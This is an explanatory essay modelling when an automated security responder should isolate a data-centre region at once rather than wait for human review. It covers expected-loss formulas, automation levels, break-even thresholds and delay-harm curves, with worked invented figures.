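# When waiting for human review costs more than automated error: how to model the choice

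## The choice between acting at once and waiting for a person

An automated responder detects suspected threats and can act against them without a person's approval. Whoever installs one must decide how much it may do alone. If it acts on every alarm, it will sometimes disrupt people who were doing nothing wrong, but if it waits for a person, a real attack continues in the meantime. Models of this choice measure both losses on the same scale. They use ideas from decision theory and from human-factors engineering, which studies how people and machines share work.

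A company that runs data centres in several regions might use an automated responder to monitor logins, network traffic and requests between programs. If the pattern in one region looks like a fast-spreading intrusion by AI agents (programs that choose and carry out their own steps towards a goal), the responder can isolate that region by cutting its links to the other regions and the internet. This keeps the intruders from spreading beyond the region, but it also takes every customer there offline. An on-call analyst could review the evidence first.

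The FBI's public notice *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) lists rapid queries to many programming interfaces, new account names that appear within seconds, and the use of newly discovered credentials among the signs of such an intrusion. Ordinary work could produce some of the same signs, for example when a customer moves its systems overnight or a security firm runs a paid test. Attackers know this, and the FBI warns that their software may label itself with reassuring words such as "authorized" or "security-scan".

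### Four outcomes, and what a reviewer changes

An event is either an attack or harmless, and the responder either raises an alarm or stays silent, so there are four possible outcomes. A hit is an alarm on an attack. A miss is silence during an attack, which lets the intruders continue until somebody notices them some other way. A false alarm is an alarm on a harmless event, and if the responder acts on it, customers lose their services needlessly. A correct silence is silence during a harmless event, which does no harm and is by far the most common outcome in a quiet data centre.

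When an alarm is raised, a human analyst can bring in information that the responder lacks, for instance by phoning the customer and learning that a security test is under way. This takes time, during which a real attack can progress. The analyst can also dismiss a real intrusion as a test, or approve the isolation of a region where nothing is wrong. Review does little to reduce missed attacks, because the analyst doesn't see events that raise no alarm.

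The analyst's error is also not always separate from the machine's. Ghanem (2026) points out in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* that a person who reads the machine's verdict before forming a view is no longer independent of it. An analyst who sees "intrusion, high confidence" at the top of an alert may do little more than approve the verdict and delay the response by several minutes.

### One count of cases

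Suppose the responder screens 1,000 events, of which 10 are real attacks. The base rate, the share of screened events that are real attacks, is then 1 in 100. If the responder raises an alarm on 9 of the 10 attacks and on 45 of the 990 harmless events, 9 of its 54 alarms are real. The posterior probability, the chance that an event is a real attack given an alarm, is therefore 1 in 6. Most alarms are false even though the responder catches nine attacks in ten, because harmless events far outnumber attacks.

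Acting at once can be the better choice even when most alarms are false. The responder should compare the expected loss of each policy, which is the sum of the losses from each possible outcome, each multiplied by its probability. For a batch of cases, adding up the losses gives the same comparison. Suppose that 9 of 54 alarms are real attacks, that a needless isolation causes 1 unit of loss, and that each real attack does 10 units of damage while the analyst deliberates. Acting on every alarm loses 45 units, all from needless isolations, while waiting loses 90 even if the analyst never makes a mistake.

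Small changes to these invented numbers reverse the answer:

| Situation | Loss from acting at once | Loss from waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 10 attacks in 1,000 events; each does 10 units of damage during review | 45 | 90 |
| As above, but each does only 4 units of damage during review | 45 | 36 |
| As in the row above, but the analyst dismisses one attack, which goes on to do 40 units of damage | 45 | 72 |
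| 10 attacks in 10,000 events; each does 10 units of damage during review | 454 | 90 |

The last row has the same attacks, responder and analyst as the first row, but more harmless events. False alarms rise to about 454, roughly 1 alarm in 50 is real, and waiting becomes much better than acting at once. A company that copies its rule from a firm under constant attack could therefore choose the much worse policy. The table leaves out the analyst's wages and the tenth attack, which raises no alarm and costs the same under either policy.

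### Who acts if nobody answers

Acting at once and waiting for approval are two points on a longer scale of automation. *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) gives a simplified version of the scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up in 1978. Its ten levels run from level 1, where the person does everything, to level 10, where the computer acts regardless of the person's input. Three levels in the middle matter most to the data-centre company, and they differ in what happens when the analyst is asleep or busy with another alarm.

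| Level | Rule | If the analyst does not respond |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Execute on approval | The region stays connected, and any real attack continues |
| 6 | Execute unless vetoed in time | The responder isolates the region when the time runs out |
| 7 | Execute, then inform | The region is already offline and stays so until someone restores it |

Level 6 is a timed handover, in which a person has control for a set time and the machine acts if they have not decided by then. A very short limit makes this effectively level 7, since nobody can read an alert in two seconds, while a very long limit makes it behave much like level 5.

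A single automation level for the whole system would hide differences between its functions. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offers a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far. As Inagaki describes it, the framework separates gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, and each can have its own level of automation. The company could let software do all of the watching and most of the diagnosis while keeping the cutting of links at level 5.

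Aviation has long kept that last step, carrying out the action, low on the scale. When two aircraft are on course to collide, the traffic alert and collision avoidance system gives the pilots an instruction, such as to climb, and they are expected to begin within five seconds. The system cannot move the aircraft itself, and pilots may disregard the advice when they are sure it is wrong. Inagaki puts this at level 4, where the computer suggests one action, but he doubts that carrying out an action should always stay so low. In 1995 the crew of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, responded immediately to a ground-proximity warning but did not retract the speed brake they had extended earlier. Inagaki argues that automatic retraction could have prevented the crash. The case for automation was unusually clear there because pilots hardly ever need full thrust and the speed brake together. In a data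 centre, it is seldom possible to rule out a harmless cause for an alarm with the same confidence.

People in the field also distinguish between a person in the loop and a person on the loop. A person in the loop has to decide before the action can happen, as at level 5, while a person on the loop watches a machine that acts by itself and can interrupt it or reverse what it did. Level 7 is on-the-loop control. Level 6 is too, since the isolation goes ahead without any decision from the analyst. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom make a similar distinction in their joint guidance on AI agents, which lists mandatory approval and live monitoring with interruption as different control points. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) likewise list interruptibility and human oversight as separate principles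 for managing agents.

A person on the loop is useful only if they can keep up with the system. The five countries' agencies concede that an agentic system's processes can outpace human monitoring. An analyst who learns of an isolation ten minutes late can still restore the region, but can't undo the ten minutes of disruption to customers.

### Why the question is pressing in late 2026

On 5 December 2026 the FBI described "a broader shift toward SI-driven, largely automated cyberattacks". SI stands for "super intelligence". Skinner (2026) explains in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that federal agencies now use this term instead of "artificial intelligence" under an executive order. The FBI named ARTEX, an autonomous penetration testing framework that attackers have repurposed, and listed "higher speed decisions" as one sign of an attack by AI agents.

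On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks. According to the summary of its statement in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years can now be found in minutes. But the weaknesses are old, and ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen. The attacks are also noisy and so easy to detect, at least until somebody builds a stealthier framework.

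Both statements bear on the data-centre company's choice, though neither settles it. Faster attackers do more damage in each minute of review, and noisy attackers make alarms more trustworthy, so both favour acting at once. But good practice stops intrusions before the company has to consider isolation, and the fewer real attacks there are among the screened events, the stronger the case for waiting. The company also needs to know how much damage its own network would suffer in the minutes its own analyst takes, because "higher speed" is not yet a quantity anyone can put into a model.

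### The case for approval and the case against it

In September 2026, Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, defended human judgement in the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026). As Martin (2026) recounts in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Chismon began from a difference between attack and defence. An attacker's software gets a clear signal of success, because an exploit either works or doesn't, but defence often has no such signal. A failed attack may do the attacker little harm, whereas a defender works on live systems, where a bad patch can take down remote access and a bad firewall rule can halt part of the business. Chismon wrote that, to some board members, a botched defence that knocks out the company's IT would look much like a successful attack, except that they cannot complain to the attacker. Because mistakes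 can do so much damage and success is so hard to measure, he holds that a person has to weigh each action and answer for it.

For AI agents in general, the five countries' agencies similarly advise organisations to require human approval before high-impact actions, and to have agents stop and escalate to a human reviewer when a situation is uncertain. That default suits an agent that handles invoices, where stopping is usually harmless. In the data centre, stopping to ask is also a risky choice, because the intruder keeps going while the agent waits.

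Britain's security minister, Jarvis (2026), made the case for acting at once in *Security Minister’s speech to CYBERUK 2026*, telling a conference in Glasgow in April: "We cannot fight a machine-speed threat with human-speed bureaucracy." He said that AI was finding vulnerabilities faster than any human team could patch them, and that the country would need defences that find and fix such flaws autonomously, at a speed and scale no human can match. The plan that followed, Cyber Shield, is a national system in which "red" agents probe networks for weaknesses and "blue" agents defend them. Computer Weekly reports that the NCSC envisages agents that would not necessarily need human intervention, though The Record adds that they would operate under the control of the organisations that own the networks. The NCSC is helping to build these defences, although its architecture chief says agentic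 defence is not ready to be relied on.

Supporters of autonomy can point to the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, which Ghanem cites. The rules of this 2025 contest, run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, barred human help. The competing systems found 54 of 63 planted vulnerabilities, produced accepted patches for 68 per cent of those they found, and discovered 18 previously unknown flaws. These results are strong evidence about finding and repairing bugs but weaker evidence about isolating a region, because a contest can check whether a planted bug is gone, while a company has no referee to tell it whether the traffic it cut off was hostile. Jarvis, too, was speaking mainly of patching, and the word "bureaucracy" hardly describes an analyst who answers within a few minutes.

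Chismon worries about the loss from a wrong action and the difficulty of knowing that it was wrong, while Jarvis worries about the loss from delay. Both can be right, and which loss is larger will depend on the action. The FBI's advice also varies by action. Constantin (2026), in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*, reports that the bureau wants automatic containment of AI attacks but human sign-off on payments. The FBI also asks organisations to vet the internet addresses it lists before blocking them, since a harmless service may now be using an address that an attacker once used.

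Accountability is harder to include in a sum of losses. Ghanem, who argues against a blanket requirement for human oversight, still holds that current rules do not allow people to delegate accountability to machines. But a person can be accountable for a rule as well as for a single decision. The five countries' agencies want system designers or operators, never the agent itself, to decide when an action needs approval. An executive who signs a policy of automatic isolation after seeing its likely losses has arguably taken more responsibility than an analyst who approves a single isolation in the middle of the night.

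### What a modeller has to find out

Inagaki's view is that qualitative discussion cannot settle who should have authority, and that the question needs mathematical models, simulations and experiments. For the data-centre company that means estimating the following, in this order:

1. The loss from each outcome, in a common unit. A needless isolation and an attack left to run are the two that matter most.
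2. Delay harm, the damage a real attack does between the alarm and the response, written as a function of time. An average per minute is not enough. If nearly all the damage falls in the first few seconds, even a fast responder saves little, and if it builds up over days, a short review is almost free.
3. The base rate. This is awkward for a threat so rare that the company may never have recorded a case.
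4. What the analyst adds: the shares of real attacks and of harmless events that the analyst would isolate, and the time each decision takes.
5. The responder's own hit rate and false-positive rate at each setting of its alarm threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks and also produces more false alarms.
6. The cost and effect of milder measures. One is a temporary hold, a limited and reversible automatic action that slows a suspected attack while a person reviews it. For a timed handover, the company also has to choose the time limit.
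7. The worst that a false alarm could plausibly do. A region that hosts an emergency-call service may need a different rule from one that hosts photo backups, however similar their average losses look.

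## Writing down the expected losses and finding the break-even point

*Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) gives a criterion for whether a person or a machine should handle a failure-detection task. It can be derived in a few lines from each candidate's miss rate and false-positive rate, the costs of wrong decisions and benefits of right ones, and the base rate of failures.

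Let p be the base rate, L the loss from an uncontained attack and C the cost of a false shutdown, meaning the needless isolation of a region. Both losses are relative to the right decision in the same situation, so a right decision costs nothing. If a machine misses a share M of attacks and wrongly treats a share F of harmless events as attacks, its expected loss per event is

pML + (1 − p)FC

A person with miss rate m and false-positive rate f has an expected loss of pmL + (1 − p)fC. The machine is the better choice when its total is smaller, which means that

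pL(m − M) > (1 − p)C(F − f)

The left side is what the machine saves by missing fewer attacks, and the right side is what it adds in false shutdowns. For a machine that misses less than the person but raises more false alarms, dividing through gives a condition on the odds of an attack:

p/(1 − p) > (C/L) × (F − f)/(m − M)

### The data-centre company's figures

The data-centre company will use one set of invented figures throughout.

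| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Events screened in a year | 10,000 |
| Base rate, p | 1 in 10,000 |
| Responder's hit rate | 0.95 |
| Responder's false-positive rate | 0.001 |
| Cost of a false shutdown, C | $1m |
| Loss from an uncontained attack, L | $100m |
| Delay harm after t minutes, D(t) | L(1 − e^(−t/30)) |
| Time a review takes | 15 minutes |
| Analyst's miss rate, m | 0.05 |
| Analyst's false-positive rate, f | 0.1 |

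The analyst's two error rates apply only to events that have already raised an alarm. An average year has one attack, which raises an alarm with probability 0.95, and 9,999 harmless events, which raise about 10 false alarms. The posterior probability q that an alarm is real is therefore 0.95/10.95, or about 8.7%.

Sheridan and Parasuraman's criterion also applies at this later stage, with q in place of p. A responder that isolates the region at every alarm has a miss rate of 0 and a false-positive rate of 1, so its expected loss per alarm is (1 − q)C, or $0.91m. The analyst's expected loss is qmL + (1 − q)fC, which is $0.434m + $0.091m, or about $0.53m. On accuracy alone, the analyst should decide unless more than 15% of alarms are real.

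But the criterion has no term for time, so an answer after 15 minutes counts the same as an immediate one. That may be reasonable for a slow fault in a factory, but it is plainly wrong for an intrusion that spreads while the analyst reads.

### Adding the harm done during review

With delay included, the expected losses per alarm are:

Acting at once: (1 − q)C

Waiting: q[(1 − m)D(t) + mL] + (1 − q)fC

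Acting at once causes a loss only when the alarm is false. Waiting can cause a loss in three ways. If the attack is real and the analyst recognises it, the company suffers the delay harm D(t) before isolation. If the analyst dismisses a real attack, the company suffers the full loss L. If the alarm is false, the analyst isolates the region unnecessarily one time in ten.

The delay-harm formula describes damage that builds quickly and then levels off because the intruders run out of new systems to reach. (The number e is about 2.718.) A real attack does 39% of its full damage, or $39.3m, in the first 15 minutes and 63% in the first 30. Damage that grows steadily, or arrives all at once after a quiet period, would need a different formula.

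A real attack under review therefore costs 0.95 × $39.3m + 0.05 × $100m, or $42.4m. Multiplying this by the posterior probability of an attack gives $3.68m, and false shutdowns that the analyst approves add $0.09m. Waiting therefore costs $3.77m per alarm, against $0.91m for acting at once. Over a year of about 11 alarms, that is $41m against $10m. Waiting for the analyst is four times as expensive as letting the machine act, even though the analyst is more accurate and the machine is wrong nine times in ten.

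Isolating a region takes its customers offline even when the attack is real, and the formulas leave this cost out. Including it would add qC to the cost of acting and q(1 − m)C to the cost of waiting. These additions differ by only about $4,000 per alarm, because the analyst nearly always isolates the region in the end.

Neither formula includes the attacks that the responder misses, because they raise no alarm and cost the same under both policies. These attacks cost p × 0.05 × L, or $500, per screened event, which is $5m a year. Subtracting one policy's loss from the other's cancels this cost, but the company needs to include it when calculating total losses or comparing two responders with different hit rates.

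The cancelled term also returns if the machine may dismiss alerts as well as act on them. In a simulation described in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), a language model isolated whatever it judged malicious with high confidence, closed the alerts it judged benign and left the rest to a person. Its median time to contain an attack was 8.9 minutes, against 28.7 minutes when a person reviewed every alert. But it contained only 17 of 73 attacks, compared with 32 under full human review. The study counts the attacks that the model closed among the losses from automation. The data-centre company's responder cannot close alerts, so the cancellation holds. A company that lets its responder close alerts needs an extra term for the real attacks it dismisses.

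### Where the answer changes

The two policies cost the same when

(1 − q)(1 − f)C = q[(1 − m)D(t) + mL]

The left side is the benefit of review, which comes from the false shutdowns that the analyst prevents. The right side is the cost of review, which is the damage that real attacks do because the response was delayed. With the company's figures, the benefit is $0.82m per alarm and the cost is $3.68m.

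The two policies have the same expected loss when the odds of an attack equal the benefit of reviewing a false alarm, $0.9m, divided by the cost of reviewing a real attack, $42.4m. These break-even odds are 0.021, which corresponds to a posterior probability of about 2.1%. The company should therefore isolate at once even if 97 alarms in 100 are false.

With the posterior held at 8.7%, waiting for human review has the same expected loss as acting automatically when the delay causes $4.7m of harm. A real attack causes that much harm in about 87 seconds, which is therefore the break-even delay. An analyst who has to wake up, log in and telephone a customer will take longer than that.

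To find the break-even base rate, we need the alarm's likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the alarm is under a real attack than under a harmless event. For the responder's alarm, it is 0.95/0.001, or 950. The odds of an attack after the alarm equal the odds before it multiplied by this ratio. Breaking even requires odds of 0.021 after the alarm, so the odds before it must be 0.021/950, which is a base rate of about 1 in 45,000.

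At 10,000 events a year, that is one attack every four and a half years. If attacks instead come once in ten years, a base rate of 1 in 100,000, the posterior probability falls to 0.94%. Acting at once then costs $0.99m per alarm and waiting costs $0.50m, so the company should wait. It might be hard to tell from the company's records whether attacks come every year or every ten years, particularly if the company is only three years old.

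At the company's figures, review costs about 4.5 times as much as it saves, and this ratio is a safety margin. Acting at once stays cheaper until a false shutdown costs $4.5m instead of $1m, an uncontained attack costs only $22m, or the responder's false-positive rate rises from 0.1% to 0.45%. But these quantities multiply one another, so several modest errors can together exceed the margin. If a false shutdown costs $2m, attacks come every two years and an uncontained one does $80m of damage, the combined error is a factor of five and waiting becomes cheaper, even though none of those errors alone would change the answer.

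### Limiting cases

Extreme inputs are a good way to test a formula, since the right answer is often obvious in advance.

With an instant review, D(t) is zero and the cost of waiting falls to $0.53m. This reproduces Sheridan and Parasuraman's result, as it should. But even an instant review isn't worth having once more than 15% of alarms are real, because the attacks that the analyst wrongly dismisses then cost more than the false shutdowns the analyst prevents.

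If the analyst made no mistakes, waiting would cost only qD(t), or $3.41m at 15 minutes. That is still nearly four times the cost of acting at once, and the break-even posterior rises only from 2.1% to 2.5%. A perfect analyst would have to answer within 200 seconds to be worth waiting for. This company would therefore gain much more from spending money to make the analyst faster than from spending it to make the analyst more accurate.

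An analyst who has no information beyond the alarm itself is as likely to isolate a region when the alarm is false as when it is real. Approving every alarm costs $4.33m per alarm, which is the cost of acting at once plus the harm from the delay. Dismissing every alarm costs qL, or $8.68m. Approving some alarms at random costs an amount between the two, so review by this analyst cannot cost less than acting at once, however short the delay.

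*Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) works through a real task of this kind, in a plant where an alert tells the control room that a milk container is empty and ready for cleaning. When the alert sounds, the probability that the container is empty is 0.99997. Checking an empty container wastes 750 shekels, while starting to clean one that still holds milk costs 5,040. The expected losses are about 750 shekels for checking and less than a fifth of a shekel for cleaning, so the operator should comply even when the alert seems wrong. That operator scores zero on the study's measure of human responsibility. In the data centre, the alarm is far less reliable and an analyst can add a lot, but review is still the worse choice because of the time it takes.

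A modeller should also always include the policy of dismissing every alarm. Ignoring an alarm costs qL and acting on it costs (1 − q)C, so acting is better only if q exceeds C/(C + L), which is 0.99% for the company. With one attack in 100,000 events, the posterior is 0.94%, just below that threshold. If the company had no analyst, it would therefore lose slightly less by ignoring every alarm than by acting on every one.

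*From Reconnaissance to Response* (2026) gives a similar threshold, using figures from the case of MGM Resorts, the casino company. Containment costs $15m, the expected loss from a successful attack is $92.58m and the probability that an exploit works is 0.739. Dividing $15m by the product of the other two figures gives 0.219, so automatic isolation begins once the posterior probability of an attack reaches about 22%. This is much higher than the data centre's 0.99% because containment costs about a fifth of what it could save, compared with a hundredth in the data centre. Both thresholds compare acting with doing nothing, so they don't show whether acting is better than asking a human reviewer.

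### Delegating to a system with different priorities

So far we have assumed that the responder shares the company's priorities. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2026) drop that assumption and study when a person (the "principal") should hand decisions to an AI system with different values. Their answer depends on how accurate the system's beliefs are, how closely its values match the principal's, and its reach, meaning the actions available to it and the problems it faces as a result.

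When the principal and the system face the same problems, the choice between them again depends on expected loss. A mistake is accepting a losing gamble or rejecting a winning one, and each mistake is weighted by its size. In one example, Alice must decide whether to open a box that holds −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability. Bob knows one value that isn't in the box, but his payoff differs from hers by an unpredictable +4 or −3. Alice does best by always opening, and her expected loss from mistakes is 1.67. Bob's is slightly higher, at 1.75, because his different priorities outweigh his better information.

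Herrmann and colleagues prove that universal delegation, handing over any decision at all, is extremely demanding. Even if the system shares the principal's values, she must have what they call total trust, which means that whenever she learns that the system's expected value for a quantity is at least some amount, her own must become at least that amount too. If their values also differ, she must come to share the system's preferences between acts once she learns its beliefs and values. Delegating one kind of decision is much easier to justify.

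The data-centre figures show why. Suppose the responder's maker tuned it as if a false shutdown cost $4m, four times the company's own estimate. At a posterior of 8.7%, it would still isolate the region, as the company wants. Now suppose the maker feared headlines about missed attacks and tuned it as if a false shutdown cost $0.3m. At one attack a year, it would still make the company's choice, but at one attack in ten years, it would isolate regions when the company would rather wait. Because the same misalignment is harmless at one attack rate and expensive at the other, permission to act should specify the alarm and conditions it covers.

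This framework has no term for time either, but one could be added through reach. A responder that acts in the first second can still stop an intrusion in one region, while an analyst who acts 15 minutes later faces a worse problem with fewer good options. To handle such differences, Herrmann and colleagues subtract gains from losses and compare the net scores. Comparing average payoffs would work better in practice, because the net score counts a rejected winning gamble twice, by adding it to the losses and removing it from the gains. Alice is about one point ahead of Bob by net score, although letting him decide would lower her average winnings only from 2.00 to 1.92.

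### Choosing a share of actions to review

Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, start from an agent that takes many actions, and look for the best share to let through without review. They call this share the agent's autonomy, a. Reviewing one action costs c, and one unreviewed action does expected harm h, which grows as autonomy rises because errors spread through later actions that nobody checked either. Their example is a purchasing agent that reads a doctored catalogue page and then places forty orders at 20% above the market price before the monthly review. With β for the strength of this spread, the expected cost per action is

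T(a) = c(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa)

Setting the slope of this curve to zero gives the best share of actions to leave unreviewed, a = (c − h)/(2βh), provided that it lies between 0 and 1. If an unreviewed action does more harm than a review costs, the best share is zero and a person should check everything. If it does less, some actions should go unreviewed. With β at 1.5 and harm at 0.8 of the review cost, the best share is about 8%. For harm at "a third" of the review cost, the book gives 78%, but that figure matches a ratio of 0.3; an exact third gives 67%. Darapaneni and colleagues present the equation as a conceptual model and say that nobody has yet estimated its parameters.

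In the formula, the review cost c is what the organisation pays someone to check an alarm. For the data-centre company, that might be a few hundred dollars of an analyst's time, while an unreviewed isolation does $0.91m of expected harm. The formula then recommends reviewing every alarm, the opposite of the earlier result, because it leaves out the damage that intruders do while an alarm waits for review. If c is instead the full $3.77m that a reviewed alarm costs, the best share of alarms to automate comes out slightly above 1 even with β at 1.5, so the company should let the responder act on every alarm.

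The spread term is still worth considering because the data-centre formulas treat each alarm as a separate event, even though a single misread software update could trigger false alarms in several regions at once.

### Mistakes that reverse the answer

The easiest mistake to make is comparing error rates without costs. If the company acts on every alarm, it makes about ten wrong decisions a year. If it waits for the analyst, it makes about one. Anyone who scores the policies by accuracy will choose to wait, even though waiting costs four times as much. A miss rate on its own is even less informative because, as *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) points out, a checker that rejects everything detects every error.

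Conversely, a good detector can make matters worse. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors that watch simulated robot arms for failing attempts. An alarm stops the robot and resets the task, which saves time if the attempt was failing and wastes it otherwise. The paper derives a break-even false-alarm rate, which is the odds of failure multiplied by the time that early stopping saves, divided by the extra cost of a needless reset. One monitor caught 88% of failures and raised false alarms on 7.25% of successful attempts, but its break-even rate was 1.01%. Even for an ideal detector that spotted every failure at the start, the break-even rate was only about 3%. Standard measures of detection and timing favoured the monitors in 61 of 75 verdicts, but none of 15 comparisons showed that stopping at their alarms cost reliably less than never intervening. Failures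 were fairly rare in the main tests, at 11 to 14% of attempts. In separate evaluations with weaker robots, which failed more often, one monitor did save money in three of six cases.

Another mistake is to count only the delay on false alarms. In an average year the analyst spends 150 minutes on false alarms and 14 on real attacks, but all of the harm from delay, about $36m a year, occurs during those 14 minutes. A manager who sees only the minutes will conclude that review wastes two and a half hours of salary.

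Some published models assign no cost to waiting. *Attributing Sensor Deviations to Degradation, Weather, or Attack in Oilfield Digital Twins* (2026) compares ways of handling suspicious sensor readings and finds that deferring the decision by six hours has the lowest expected cost in 113 of 144 settings. The paper acknowledges that its model leaves out the cost of waiting. Deciding at once becomes preferable if an attack in progress causes more than roughly 0.4 to 0.8% of the full loss per hour, which the paper calls "a low bar". In the data centre, an attack causes 39% of the full loss in a quarter of an hour, well above that threshold.

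A model can also account for delay carefully but assume that reviewers never make mistakes. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) counts the losses from each period a task stays unfinished, from interrupting the person and from using their time, but it assumes that every answer is correct. This isolates the question of timing, and it may do little harm when the agent is asking which time zone a sales report should use. The assumption is harder to defend when an analyst is assessing a possible intrusion at three in the morning. For the company, it hardly matters if reviews take 15 minutes, because most of the loss then comes from delay, but it reverses the recommendation for reviews that take between 87 and 200 seconds. At two minutes, a model with a perfect analyst puts the cost of waiting at $0.56m and recommends it over acting at once, which costs $0.91m. With the company's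 actual analyst, waiting costs $1.06m.

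## Measuring the harm done while a person deliberates

The $39.3m of harm from a real attack during a 15-minute review depends on an assumed damage curve and review time, and the company could be wrong about both. If damage starts slowly and doubles every few minutes, little harm occurs during a review that always takes 15 minutes, so the company should wait. But if reviews only average 15 minutes and some run much longer, waiting can again be the worse choice under the same curve.

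### Harm that prompt action would have prevented

Delay harm is the difference between two versions of the same attack. In one, the responder isolates the region at the alarm, and in the other, the analyst isolates it t minutes later. Let H(s) be the total damage if isolation comes s minutes after the intrusion began. If the responder would have cut the links at minute a, then

D(t) = H(a + t) − H(a)

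Suppose the intruders copy a customer database before the alarm, causing $20m of damage, and the total reaches $60m by the time the analyst isolates the region. D(t) is $40m, because no response to the alarm could have prevented the earlier theft. After a real breach, the total bill is the easiest figure to find, but it includes the early theft and much of the cost of the investigation. Using it as D(t) would overstate the case for acting at once.

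The harm done during a review also depends on when the alarm comes. When damage doubles every five minutes, an alarm that comes five minutes later doubles the harm done by a review of any given length (until there is nothing left to lose), because twice as many compromised machines are causing damage when the review begins. If damage is levelling off, a later alarm reduces the harm done during the review because there is less left to lose. On the company's original curve, a ten-minute delay in the alarm would cut D(t) by 28%.

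### Four shapes of delay harm

The four curves below all stop at $100m, the company's loss from an uncontained attack.

| Shape | Example of D(t) | What produces it |
|---|---|---|
| Hard deadline | Nothing before 20 minutes, $100m after | One irreversible step, such as deleting the backups or reaching the system that controls every region |
| Steady loss | $1m a minute | A fixed limit on the attack's speed, such as the capacity of the link that carries stolen data out |
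| Levelling off | $100m × (1 − e^(−t/30)) | Intruders who take the most valuable systems first, or who are running out of new ones |
| Doubling | $0.1m × (2^(t/5) − 1) | Intruders who use each captured machine or password to capture more |

The doubling curve reaches $0.7m after 15 minutes, $6.3m after 30 and $51m after 45. It hits the $100m cap just before minute 50. An analyst watching such an attack for the first 15 minutes would see very little damage.

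An attack can also speed up or slow down as it proceeds. An infection in a network typically keeps doubling while most machines are still healthy, then slows as it runs out of targets. If the detector raises the alarm early, the analyst deliberates while the infection is still doubling, whereas a slower detector may not raise it until growth is leveling off. A company that replaces its detector should therefore estimate D(t) again.

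### The parts of a review

The time t runs from when the responder isolates the region to when the analyst does. It has five parts, which the company can measure separately.

| Part | What the incident log records | What a drill can add |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Time from the alarm until the analyst opens it | Unannounced test alarms at night and on holidays |
| Gathering facts | Times of searches and of calls to the customer | A customer contact who is slow to pick up |
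| Reaching someone with authority | Times of the first call and of the answer | Calls to the real rota, including deputies |
| Deciding | Time from the answer to the recorded order | Conflicting evidence and an observer with a stopwatch |
| Executing | Time from the order until traffic stops | Isolation of a spare test region |

Executing counts only to the extent that the analyst is slower than the responder, which also needs time to cut the links.

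The third part is often the easiest to shorten. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) advises organisations to rehearse their response plans and to name people who may carry out containment actions that have been approved and tested in advance. If the on-call analyst is one of those people, they can act without waking a manager for approval.

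Columbus (2026), in *AI agents are making security's breakout-time metric obsolete*, reports response times published by the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, a nonprofit run by volunteers. On 21 September 2026 attackers broke into its ticketing system through two previously unknown flaws, and AI agents ran the rest of the attack. The institute took 19 minutes to detect the intrusion, 19 hours to mount its first response, during which it drew up a containment plan, and another nine hours to contain the attack. Its volunteers had to assemble in person, so a company with a night shift should respond much faster. But nearly all of the institute's delay came after detection, so detecting the intrusion sooner would hardly have helped.

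Incident logs are an imperfect source of review times because most logged reviews are of false alarms, which one phone call may settle. D(t) depends on how long the analyst takes to review a real attack. The company has about one attack a year, too few to estimate that time from the logs, so it will need to run drills.

Logs also tend to leave out reviews that never finished. Suppose that reviewers answered 18 of 20 alarms, in 12 minutes on average, and that the other two had each been open for an hour when the shift ended. If every review has the same chance of ending in each minute, the right estimate of the average review time is the total time spent, 336 minutes, divided by the 18 completed reviews, which is nearly 19 minutes rather than the log's 12. On the doubling curve, this raises the expected harm from $3.7m to $11m. The company's break-even harm is $4.7m, so leaving out the two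 unfinished reviews would reverse its decision.

### Why the average review time misleads

Suppose review times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 15 minutes. A review then has the same chance of ending in the next minute however long it has already lasted, and the share still running after t minutes is e^(−t/15). Half of all reviews finish within 10.4 minutes, but 14% last more than half an hour and 3.6% last more than 50 minutes.

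The expected harm is the rate of damage at each moment times the share of reviews still running, added up over time. On the curve that levels off, damage accrues at a rate of (L/30)e^(−t/30). Multiplying this by the share of reviews still running, e^(−t/15), gives (L/30)e^(−t/10), since 1/30 + 1/15 = 1/10. The total over time is 10 × L/30, or L/3, so the expected harm is $33m, less than the $39m for a review of exactly 15 minutes.

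For the doubling curve, write k for the growth rate, which is ln 2/5, or 0.1386 a minute. Damage accrues at $0.1m × ke^(kt) until it reaches the cap at 49.8 minutes. Multiplying by the share of reviews still running changes the exponent from 0.1386t to 0.0720t. The expected harm is then

$0.1m × (0.1386/0.0720) × (e^(0.0720 × 49.8) − 1) = $6.8m

A review that takes exactly 15 minutes costs $0.7m. More than half of the $6.8m comes from the 3.6% of reviews that run past the cap, by which point everything is lost.

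| Shape | Harm if every review takes 15 minutes | Expected harm if reviews vary and average 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Hard deadline at 20 minutes | $0 | $26m |
| Steady loss | $15m | $15m |
| Levelling off | $39m | $33m |
| Doubling | $0.7m | $6.8m |

For a given average review time, variation lowers the expected harm when damage is slowing down, because finishing early prevents more harm than finishing late by the same amount adds. Variation raises the expected harm when damage is speeding up. The average review time is enough to calculate expected harm only when damage accumulates at a steady rate. With a hard deadline, variation can raise or lower the expected harm. If the deadline fell at 10 minutes, a fixed 15-minute review would always be too late, while variable reviews with the same average would meet it about half the time.

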